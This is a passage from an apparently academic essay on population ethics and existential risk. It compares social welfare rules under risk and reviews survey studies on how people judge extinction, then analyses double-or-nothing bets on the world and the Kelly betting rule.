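An ex ante rule evaluates each person's prospect and then combines the results. An ex post rule evaluates each possible final distribution of welfare and then averages the results, weighted by probability. Harsanyi's sum is the same either way. Rheinberger and Treich observe that ex ante rules are always neutral about catastrophes, because they consider only individual prospects. An ex post rule can be sensitive to catastrophes, but only if it gives up separability, the property that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

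*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) derives a family of such rules from three requirements. First, an option is better if each of its possible results is better. Second, when there is no risk, an outcome that is better for everyone is better overall. Third, when everyone is sure to share the same fate, the planner follows their common expected utility. These requirements lead to the expected equally-distributed equivalent, the rule applied earlier to Together and Lottery.

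Under the square-root version, an outcome in which 90% of people have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0 is as good as one in which everyone has 0.81 (0.9²). A 10% chance that everyone dies scores 0.9, because everyone fares equally whatever happens. A planner using this rule therefore prefers a 10% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of 10% of people.

Fleurbaey accepts this kind of ranking. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may well kill nobody. He thinks avoiding catastrophes appeals to people because they worry that a disaster in one generation could prevent later generations from existing. He says this worry has no place in his framework, which already includes everyone relevant. But his population is fixed, so the framework doesn't cover a disaster that affects who will exist. If we extend it to include the 10¹²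 possible future people and give them 0 if they never exist, the certain deaths score about 0.998 and the shared risk still scores 0.9. This extension requires the disputed comparison between existing and never existing, but it fits his explanation of why people fear catastrophes.

The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rule in 2008 that can be catastrophe averse. As Rheinberger and Treich present it, the rule averages the following score over the possible outcomes:

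(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εuₙ)].

Each u is one person's utility, and ε sets the attitude to catastrophe. If ε is 0.2, one survivor has a value of 1 and two have a value of 1.8, so the first death lowers the total by 0.8 and the second lowers it by 1. An even chance that both survive or both die scores 0.9, which is worse than the score of 1 for the certain survival of exactly one. A negative ε reverses this ranking and produces catastrophe acceptance.

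The table applies three rules to the present population of 8 billion, ignoring future people. Each rule's scale runs from 0 (everyone dies) to 1 (everyone survives). Bommier and Zuber's rule is calculated with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Rule | 10% chance that everyone dies | Certain death of a random 10% | Share of certain deaths as bad as the 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% |
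| Fleurbaey's rule with square roots | 0.90 | 0.81 | 5.1% |
| Bommier and Zuber's rule | 0.90 | 0.93 | 14.5% |

Both alternatives to the sum violate ex ante Pareto. A planner using the square-root rule would choose a 10% chance of extinction over the certain death of a random 6%, although this raises everyone's risk of dying from 6% to 10%. A planner using Bommier and Zuber's rule would accept the certain death of a random 14% to avoid the 10% chance of extinction, although this raises everyone's risk from 10% to 14%. Any rule that ranks one of the two original disasters above the other, and doesn't change abruptly in response to tiny differences, will have this problem, because we can make the lower-ranked option slightly better for everyone without changing the ranking.

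Fleurbaey replies that the planner knows some people are certain to lose, and that she should give priority to what the worst-off would want if they were fully informed.

He takes another objection more seriously. Suppose Ann can have a welfare of 2 for certain or an even chance of 5 or 0, while Bob has 2 whatever she does. The gamble gives Ann an expected welfare of 2.5, but under the square-root rule it scores about 1.92, less than the sure option's 2. The planner refuses the gamble because of Bob, even though it doesn't affect him. The same would be true if Bob had lived a thousand years ago, so the welfare of the dead would limit the risks that living people may take.

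Fleurbaey proved that respecting the gambles such a subgroup shares, together with his dominance requirement, leads to a weighted sum of welfare. He defends his rule by noting that, like principles of sustainability, it discourages risks that could leave later generations worse off than their ancestors. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) gives a way to disregard the dead while keeping some aversion to inequality, but the rule must then take a special multiplicative form, which works only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

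### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought it was between the two wars.

In a population of 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the total war kills 80 million more. If only those deaths matter, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the wars. But if the 80 million survivors would recover and 10¹² good lives would follow, then on the total view the difference between the wars is about 126 times as large as the difference between peace and the 99% war. As few as 7.84 billion future lives would make the two differences equal.

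These figures assume that recovery is certain. If its probability is r, the 99% war also destroys an expected (1 − r) × 10¹² future lives. The difference between the two wars is then larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war only if r exceeds about 50.4%. Someone who shares Parfit's values but doubts that the survivors could rebuild may therefore think that the 99% war does most of the damage.

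### Experiments on the badness of extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his war that kills 99% of people with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

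They compared this control condition with four others. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, they asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and reminded them that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe. In the fourth, the utopia condition, they told participants that humanity would recover and go on to a very long future, better than today in every way. The table gives the share of eligible participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

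| Condition | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 46.6% | 28.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term consequences | 50.3% | 39.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

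Most members of the public gave the answer Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. The results of the zebra and sterilisation conditions, which they designed to weaken the focus on victims, support this, although the sterilisation effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the US sample. In both countries, the long-term reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

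The results also fit other explanations. Participants in the control condition were told nothing about recovery, so some may have doubted that it would happen. Those in the utopia condition were told both that recovery was guaranteed and that the future would be much better, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Other participants may have thought about future people but given them little weight. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

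*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of people in the United States and China, though these did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In three surveys, between 66% and 70% of respondents said extinction would be bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

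The median American respondent in one of the surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them the same question about a risk to a city of one million before asking about human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how people prioritised extinction against other problems.

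In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes training in expected-value reasoning and were told to use it in their answers. Most passed the practice problems, yet they gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may already reason roughly this way, may not know how to apply the method to extinction, or may hold priorities that such calculations don't easily change.

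## How views about creating people change the verdict

To judge how bad extinction would be, a planner has to know how much creating a person is worth. The population views introduced earlier differ on this, so they lead to different verdicts on the standing gamble. In the table below, the critical level is 0.5 and the suffering-weighted view counts each bad life ten times. An empty future has no average welfare, so we stipulate a value of zero for it under the average view.

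| View | Sure option | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹⁰ | 0.6 × 10¹² − 0.1 × 10¹² = 5 × 10¹¹ | Gamble |
| Average | 1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | Sure option |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 0.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10¹² − 0.1 × 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10¹¹ | Gamble |
| Only bad lives count | 0 | −0.1 × 10¹² = −10¹¹ | Sure option |
| Suffering multiplied by 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.6 × 10¹² − 0.1 × 10 × 10¹² = −4 × 10¹¹ | Sure option |

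With a critical level c, the gamble is worth (0.5 − 0.7c) × 10¹² and the sure option is worth (1 − c) × 10¹⁰, so the gamble is better only if c is below about 0.71. A suffering weight k has the same effect as m, the badness of misery, in the earlier break-even calculation, so the gamble is better only if k is below 5.9.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The theorems about risk described earlier are the main support for the total view. The view sets its critical level at zero on the simple grounds that a life adds value if it is worth living.

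The best-known objection is Parfit's repugnant conclusion: for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. If a barely good life has a welfare of 0.01, slightly more than a trillion of them would be better than ten billion lives at a welfare of 1. Similarly, the planner would still accept the standing gamble if its trillion good lives had a welfare of only 0.19 each, since its expected value in trillions would be 0.6 × 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.014, which exceeds 0.01.

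*Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2023) shows that risk creates a further problem for the total view. Without risk, the view never ranks a population of good lives below a population of bad ones. But suppose the planner can swap her sure ten billion good lives for a 99% chance of a trillion bad lives and a 1% chance of a huge number of lives at 0.01. The 99% chance lowers expected welfare by 9.9 × 10¹¹, and she also gives up a certain 10¹⁰, so the swap raises expected welfare if the 1% chance contributes more than 10¹². Any number of barely good lives above 10¹⁶ is enough. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call this the Risky Very Sadistic Conclusion, because the planner almost certainly ends up with mass misery when she could have had a good future.

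One objection is that this result comes from the continuity axiom of expected utility and has nothing to do with populations. Arrhenius and Stefánsson accept that the result comes largely from continuity, but they reply that we can still learn something about the total view from the case, because people praise that view for never ranking misery above good lives.

The objection has some force. The total view still ranks the trillion bad lives as the worst outcome, and only the unlimited prize makes the risk acceptable. A planner could therefore keep the total view's ranking of outcomes and change her rule for handling risk.

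### The average view and people who have already lived

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion in its original form, since a trillion lives at 0.01 have an average of 0.01. Harsanyi argued for the average view in 1953 on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of being any member of the society she chose would want the one with the highest average welfare. But this assumes that she will exist whichever society she chooses, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson note that, strictly speaking, the argument applies only when the number of people is fixed.

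Repugnant outcomes return for the average view when risk is involved. Suppose a planner who maximizes expected average welfare can choose between ten billion lives at a welfare of 1 for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of a vast population at 0.01 and a 1% chance of a single person at 100. The gamble's expected average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.01, so she takes it. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call such results the Risky Repugnant Conclusion. The average view would avoid it if there were a cap on how well any one life can go.

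The average view's rejection of the standing gamble is also less secure than it looks in the table, because the view averages over everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 10¹¹ people have already lived, with an average welfare of b. The sure option then gives an overall average of 0.909b + 0.091, and the gamble gives an expected average of 0.364b + 0.455. The gamble is better whenever b is below two-thirds. If past lives were neutral on average (b = 0), the gamble would give an expected average of 0.455, compared with 0.091 for the sure option. A planner who holds the average view therefore needs to know how well people lived in the past before she can choose between the two options.

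With 10¹³ unaffected lives, the threshold for b rises to 0.71, the same as on the critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, in general, the average view converges to a critical-level view as the unaffected population grows, with the critical level equal to the average welfare of the unaffected lives. They argue that the real unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter in practice, so arguments from the vast size of the future may succeed even for people who reject adding up lives.

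Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, derives another rule for extending the average view to risk, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of people. The standing gamble then scores 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7 × 10¹¹, or about 0.71, still below the sure option's 1. This rule needs no stipulation about empty futures, but the probability of extinction drops out of the calculation. A 1% chance of a trillion good lives and a 99% chance of extinction scores 1, the same as ten billion good lives for certain.

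### Critical levels and critical ranges

A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion without requiring the planner to know how well past people lived. At a critical level of 0.5, each life with welfare 0.01 lowers the total by 0.49, so no number of such lives can be better than ten billion good lives.

The drawback is that lives worth living can make the world worse. A trillion bad lives have a value of −1.5 × 10¹², while four trillion lives worth living, each at a welfare of 0.1, have a value of −1.6 × 10¹². The planner must prefer the trillion bad lives, an instance of what Arrhenius named the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Such choices arise more easily under risk. An even chance of extinction or a trillion bad lives is worth −7.5 × 10¹¹, so she would choose it over two trillion lives at 0.1 for certain.

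The Risky Repugnant Conclusion also applies here. The planner would give up ten billion good lives for a 99% chance of a trillion lives at welfare 0.01 and a 1% chance of 100 trillion good lives.

Any precise critical level looks arbitrary, so some philosophers use a range instead. They count one option as better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 0.5, the standing gamble is better than the sure option at every level. With a range from 0 to 0.8, the gamble is better at low levels and the sure option is better at high levels, so neither is better overall, and they are not equally good either.

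With the wider range, the gamble remains incomparable both with a sure option of 400 billion good lives and with certain extinction. This incomparability can also prevent harm to existing people from making a policy worse. Suppose a policy would lower the welfare of ten billion existing people from 1 to −1, a total loss of 2 × 10¹⁰, and would have a 10% chance of adding a trillion lives at 0.4. At a critical level of zero, the chance of extra lives is worth 4 × 10¹⁰, which outweighs the harm. The policy is therefore not worse than doing nothing, even though adding those lives without the harm would not be an improvement.

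### How widely repugnant conclusions spread

The risky cases share a simple cause. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that if a view places no upper limit on value and ranks prospects by expected value, then some gamble with an arbitrarily high chance of a terrible population beats a wonderful population for certain. Let V(x) be the value of the wonderful population, V(y) the value of the terrible one and p the chance of the terrible one. The gamble wins if the value of its remaining prize exceeds

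[V(x) − pV(y)] / (1 − p),

and without an upper limit, some prize always does. The authors see this as a possible motive for limiting value, though they are sceptical of such limits.

In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that many views about population imply repugnant conclusions even without risk. The usual definition of such a conclusion compares two populations with no members in common, but every actual choice leaves some lives unaffected, including those of everyone already dead. Suppose ten people will have a welfare of −10 whatever a planner does, and she can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The first option raises the average to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, because the misery is averaged over many more people. The average view therefore favours adding the barely good lives, while the total view favours adding the excellent ones.

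They prove that a wide class of views, including the total and average views, has an even stronger implication. Given some background population of unaffected lives, it is better to create many terrible lives along with enough barely good ones than to create any given number of excellent lives. Variable-value views count extra lives for less as the population grows. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) find that, under plausible assumptions about the world's population, anyone who rejects the total view as repugnant should find these views repugnant too.

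Critical-level views fall outside the main theorem, but they can rank a smaller, worse-off population above a larger, better-off one. With a critical level of 0.5, for example, ten billion lives at welfare 0.1 rank above a trillion lives at 0.4. To cover such views, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition of a repugnant conclusion so that tiny benefits to existing people count alongside barely good new lives. They conclude that repugnance can't be a reason to prefer one view to another, since every plausible view implies some version of the repugnant conclusion.

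Their argument is strongest for unaffected people in the distant past, who seem irrelevant to whether a choice is repugnant. But a defender of the average view thinks unaffected lives are relevant to which outcome is better, and may think they are also relevant to whether a choice is repugnant. The broadened definition is easier to resist, because it includes familiar conflicts between large benefits to a few people and small benefits to many.

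Might risk help to resolve these conflicts? Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise, so Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider whether probabilities could rescue population ethics in a similar way. They start from three conditions:

- If two equal-sized populations each have perfect equality, the one with higher welfare is better.
- Enough extra people can make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare.
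- Some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The second condition allows a series of small steps from a population with excellent lives to a huge one with barely good lives, where each population is at least as good as the one before. By the first condition, a population of the same huge size with slightly better but still barely good lives is better than the last in the series. It is therefore better than the population with excellent lives, which contradicts the third condition. The contradiction returns if every population faces the same 30% chance of extinction, assuming that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is also better in some state. The proof doesn't require every pair of populations to be comparable, so critical ranges do not avoid the contradiction.

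### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

On a strict person-affecting view, new lives don't count in themselves, whether good or bad, so both options in the standing example score zero. Few people are willing to ignore a trillion miserable lives. Many are drawn instead to the asymmetry, the view that we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives but need not create people who would certainly have good ones. The usual argument for it is that a person who suffers has a complaint against whoever created her, while a person who never exists has no complaint.

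The table uses the simplest version, which counts each bad life as −1 and each good life as 0. On this version, if just one of the sure option's ten billion lives were bad, certain extinction would be better. Thomas discusses a small case with the same structure, in which two people with good lives and one with a slightly bad life could be added without affecting anyone else. The argument from victims seems to imply that adding them is wrong. By the same reasoning, extinction would be better than any long future, since any long future will contain some bad lives.

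Thomas doesn't find this verdict compelling. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The good lives may justify creating all three people without requiring it.

The asymmetry is harder to state under uncertainty because its two halves cover only lives that would certainly be bad or certainly be good. A child with a 95% chance of a good life and a 5% chance of a bad one fits neither. If the chance of a good life can't offset the chance of a bad one, the asymmetry implies that almost all procreation is wrong. If it can, a theory needs a rule for weighing the two chances against each other.

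Expected utility provides no ready answer, because it assumes transitivity, and the asymmetry seems to violate it. Consider three options for Adam, who exists in any case, and another person who may be created:

| Option | Adam | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | nobody |
| Generous | 9 | Eve, 10 |
| Stingy | 10 | Beth, 1 |

Suppose creating good lives can't justify making those who would exist anyway worse off. Then the planner ought to choose Alone over Generous. She ought to choose Generous over Stingy if she cares about how well future people live, even when her choice determines who they are. But when the options are Alone and Stingy, she may choose either, since Stingy harms nobody and adds a good life.

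Thomas handles risk with three principles about when two choices deserve the same treatment. First, the treatment depends on each person's probability of facing each pair of results, one under each option, and not on which states of the world produce them. Second, within a state, it depends on how many people face each pair of results, and not on who they are. Third, duplicating everyone along with their interests doesn't change it. Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts about risk-free choices determine its verdicts about all risky ones.

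He applies this to a theory that requires improvements to future lives, even if they change who exists, and forbids creating people at a cost to those who exist anyway. Under risk, the theory uses expected numbers and expected total welfare. It first compares the welfare of people who exist under both options, then that of the other people, up to the number that both options contain. Any surplus people count only if their lives are bad.

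In the standing example, suppose no individual would exist under both options. The gamble has an expected 7 × 10¹¹ people with a total expected welfare of 5 × 10¹¹. If we divide that welfare in proportion to numbers, ten billion of those people have a total of 7.1 × 10⁹, which is less than the sure option's 10¹⁰. The surplus people beyond those ten billion have good lives on balance, so they add nothing, and the planner ought to take the sure option. If the alternative to the gamble were certain extinction, everyone in the gamble would be surplus, and she could permissibly choose either.

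This theory no longer favours extinction, but it still has hard cases. The planner would have to refuse a gamble with a 99.99% chance of a trillion good lives and a 0.01% chance of a trillion bad ones, because average welfare would be 0.9998 instead of 1. Leaving aside harm to people now alive, she could also exchange her sure ten billion good lives for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a trillion good lives. The long-term future still matters on such views, and Thomas expects a great many of them to support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

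### Multiplying suffering

On a suffering-weighted view, good lives have some value, but bad ones count for more. The view appeals to people who think no ordinary pleasure is as good as the worst pain is bad, and who would want many happy years to make up for one year of agony.

A positive critical level has a similar effect in the running example. At a level of 0.71, each good life adds 0.29 and each bad life subtracts 1.71, about 5.9 times as much. The two views differ on lives that are only slightly good, which a critical-level view can count as a loss.

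The weight may describe how bad the miserable lives are for the people who live them. In that case the planner can accept the total view, and the −1 in the standing example understated their misery. Alternatively, the weight may be an extra moral weight on top of each person's own welfare, in which case it conflicts with ex ante Pareto. Suppose everyone in a fixed population can either have a neutral life for certain or share a gamble with an 80% chance of a good life for all and a 20% chance of a bad life for all. The gamble gives each person an expected welfare of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a weight of 5 on bad lives, its moral value is 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the planner refuses it even though it raises everyone's expected welfare.

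It also matters whether the weight applies to whole lives or to suffering within them. A life with three units of happiness and two of suffering has a welfare of 1. If the planner doubles the suffering before subtracting it, the same life scores −1. If all the good lives in the sure option were like this, she would prefer extinction to ten billion people who were glad to be alive.

### Recovery after a smaller catastrophe

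Parfit's ranking of the two wars assumed that the survivors would recover. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use models of population growth to challenge this assumption. They grant that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, regardless of when people live them, and that most of those lives lie in the far future.

The long-term value ratio is the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, divided by the share of present lives that would be lost. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity but the population soon recovered, the ratio would be close to zero.

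Using the ratio to measure cost-effectiveness assumes that governments care only about present people and spend on each risk until the last dollar does as much good against one risk as against any other. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity is half as bad for present people as extinction, so the last dollar spent on preventing it must reduce its probability by twice as much. A philanthropist who cares about the whole future can then compare risks by their ratios alone.

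Whether population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until population returns to its former level.
- In the social determinants model, custom fixes the size of families. If half of humanity died, population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been.
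- In the Barro-Becker model, parents value both their own consumption and their children. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes time away from work more costly.

In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of the Barro-Becker model, the long-run loss is proportionally smaller than the initial loss if less than about 13% of people die, and larger if more do. The ratio of long-run to initial loss peaks when about 35% die. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that some smaller catastrophes could have ratios above 1.

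They are more confident in a result about catastrophes that destroy people and capital together. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, buildings and machines. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages don't change and people have no new economic reason to have more or fewer children. The population stays 50% lower, and the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. If this held for Parfit's 99% war, that war would already eliminate 99% of future lives, and extinction would eliminate only the remaining 1%. In a summary of the later book chapter, Alexandrie adds that none of the three models implies recovery if the catastrophe also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

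Alexandrie and Eden combine malaria nets with investment to show that such effects could matter to a donor. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000, and the average person's share of the world's capital is about $40,000. By spending $45,000 on both, a donor could add one person without reducing capital per head. If that proportional increase in population lasted for ever, and the future held 10²⁴ expected lives, each $100 would add about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. The corresponding estimate for biosecurity, by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, is 2 × 10⁸, less than a thousandth as many.

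Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely. They also ignore the effect of population size on technological progress. Economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, but it could apply again if evolution favoured larger families or if artificial intelligence drove growth until it reached the limits of energy or land. The population would then probably recover from a catastrophe that spared natural resources. Permanently expanding those resources could still be about as valuable as preventing extinction, because it would raise the population they can support.

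The assumption about governments may be the weaker point. If governments do too little to prevent extinction even for the sake of people now alive, the first dollars spent on preventing it could achieve far more than the ratio implies. The models challenge the claim that preventing extinction is always the best use of money, but they don't imply that extinction is any less bad.

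## Double-or-nothing bets on the whole world

A planner who accepts the total view knows how much a new life is worth, but she still has to decide how much risk to take to create new lives. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about an extreme case. Bankman-Fried had agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and he felt strongly that utilitarians should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play and keep playing, double or nothing.

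Bankman-Fried accepted the bet on the condition that the two Earths were in universes that don't interact. Otherwise, humanity might have colonised the second planet anyway, and copying Earth would not double the value. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The interview was recorded in January 2022 and released that March. FTX collapsed in November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as willing to "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) reposted the exchange alongside Kaplan's remark. The fraud doesn't settle whether the bet is a good one, because staking customers' money without permission would be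 wrong at any odds.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but it also multiplies the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.69 |
| 100 | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

Some people object to playing even one round, while others object only to a policy of never stopping. Still others deny that two Earths are twice as good as one.

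### Whether two Earths are twice as good

The bet's expected gain is small, so slight doubts about the prize can make the bet unfavourable. If Earth's future is worth 1, the second Earth must add at least 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, for one round to break even. A 4% chance that the second Earth never appears would cancel the advantage.

Bankman-Fried's caveat matters for the same reason. Suppose that, without the bet, humanity would still have a probability q of eventually creating an equally good civilisation on the second planet. Refusing is then worth 1 + q and playing is still worth 1.02, so the bet is unfavourable if q is above 2%.

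Some population views reject the bet whatever the answer to these questions. On the average view, winning gains nothing, because a second Earth as happy as the first leaves the average unchanged. On a strict person-affecting view, everyone now alive takes a 49% risk of death and gets nothing in return. A critical-level view still favours the bet if the lives on both Earths are equally good and above the critical level, because two Earths are then worth twice as much as one.

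### The case for betting once

Someone who agrees that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, but still refuses a single round, rejects expected value. The best argument against this position starts from the prospects of individuals, as in the earlier derivation of the total view. Suppose the two Earths would have equal populations. A person equally likely to belong to either population has a 50% chance of living if the planner refuses the bet and a 51% chance if the planner accepts it. If a higher chance of a good life is better for that person, then the bet is better for them too. This argument doesn't depend on gains and losses evening out over many rounds.

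A defender of the bet can add that people underestimate the prize. The second Earth would contain as many friendships, childhoods and discoveries as the first, but people find it easier to picture losing this world than gaining another. If two Earths still seem too few, Cowen could offer a thousand or a million. Anyone who would accept the bet for some number of Earths agrees that a large enough prize can justify the risk, and disagrees only about how large it must be.

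One reply is that people now alive already know which Earth they are on. The bet cuts their chance of surviving from near certainty to 51%, for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist. The defender treats the two groups alike, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks existing people have a stronger claim. Another reply is that no planner has the authority to impose such a risk on billions of people without their consent. Even if this is right, it doesn't settle how those people should vote if the planner asked them.

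Bankman-Fried himself asked how anyone would know that the offer was real. If the true chance of winning were 49% rather than 51%, the expected number of Earths would fall from 1.02 to 0.98. No one could estimate the odds of an unprecedented event that precisely. This is a strong reason to refuse any real offer on these terms, though it doesn't apply to the hypothetical case.

The defender faces a harder problem because her argument for the first bet applies equally to the next. After a win, the planner has two Earths and a 51% chance of turning them into four. If the planner was right to stake one Earth to gain another, there seems to be the same reason to stake two to gain two more.

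### Why an expected-value maximiser never stops

For any fixed number of rounds, playing one more raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so no number of rounds is best. But a planner who never stops will lose everything with probability 1, on average after about two rounds. Her policy has an expected value of zero, which is worse than never playing.

Bankman-Fried's hope for an enormously valuable existence is therefore reasonable if the number of rounds is fixed, however slim the chance, but not if the game never ends. A planner who maximises expected value can also reject the policy of never stopping. She could commit in advance to ten rounds, with an expected value of 1.22 Earths. But if she survived all ten, she would have the same reason to play an eleventh.

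Valuing each extra Earth less doesn't solve this. Suppose she values N Earths at √N. She refuses Cowen's bet, since 0.51 × √2 is only 0.72. But if a win quadruples the number of Earths, the bet is worth 0.51 × √4 = 1.02, and each further bet on quadrupling is again worth 2% more than stopping. For any utility function without an upper limit, some series of growing prizes has the same effect. If her utility were bounded, she would eventually stop, because no further prize could double the utility she already had.

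Repeating a favourable bet usually makes it look safer, but in Cowen's game it makes ruin more likely, because a single loss ends play and wipes out every earlier gain. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a favourable coin-toss bet. The colleague refused one toss but said he would take a hundred, which would almost certainly leave him with a profit. Samuelson objected that a hundred bets also carry a small chance of a much larger loss.

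### The Kelly rule

Gamblers who reinvest their winnings face a milder version of the same problem. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over an unreliable wire while he can still bet on them at even money. Staking all his capital on every bet maximises his expected capital, but if he continues indefinitely he will go broke with probability 1.

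Suppose instead that he stakes a fraction f of his capital each time and wins with probability p. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run, the logarithm of his capital grows per bet by

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is largest when f = 2p − 1. At a 51% chance of winning he should stake only 2% of his capital. His capital would then typically take about 3,500 bets to double.

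Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* gives an example in which a gambler has a 2/3 chance of winning an even-money bet each day for 20 days. Staking everything each day multiplies his expected fortune by 315, but leaves him with nothing 99.97% of the time. If he follows the Kelly rule and stakes a third of his fortune each day, his expected fortune grows only about eightfold, but his median result is about two and a half times what he started with.

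The rule gives the same bets as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, a utility function on which each doubling is worth the same amount. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He did not claim that the gambler values each doubling equally. He contrasts this case with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected winnings.

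Kelly's argument requires a gambler who can reinvest his profits and control how much he stakes, but the planner in Cowen's game must stake the whole world or nothing. If she maximised the expected logarithm of the number of Earths, extinction would have a value of minus infinity, and she would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it for any finite prize. That absolute refusal violates continuity, and an argument about long-run growth can't justify it for a bet she faces only once.

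Suppose humanity had a hundred Earths and could stake as few as two at a time. It could then follow the Kelly rule, but a planner who values Earths linearly would still prefer to stake all of them. After ten rounds, she would expect 122 Earths by staking everything and only about 100.4 by staking 2% each time. Kelly conceded that when betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

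Samuelson pressed this point in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). He later granted, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted 2011), that a Kelly bettor would almost certainly beat him over a long enough series, but he wanted to bet according to his own tastes for risk. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016), Ziemba lists maximising the median result as one of the Kelly rule's advantages. The median is a poor guide to bets on the whole world. One round of Cowen's game has a median result of two Earths, since the chance of winning is above half, but two rounds have a median of none.

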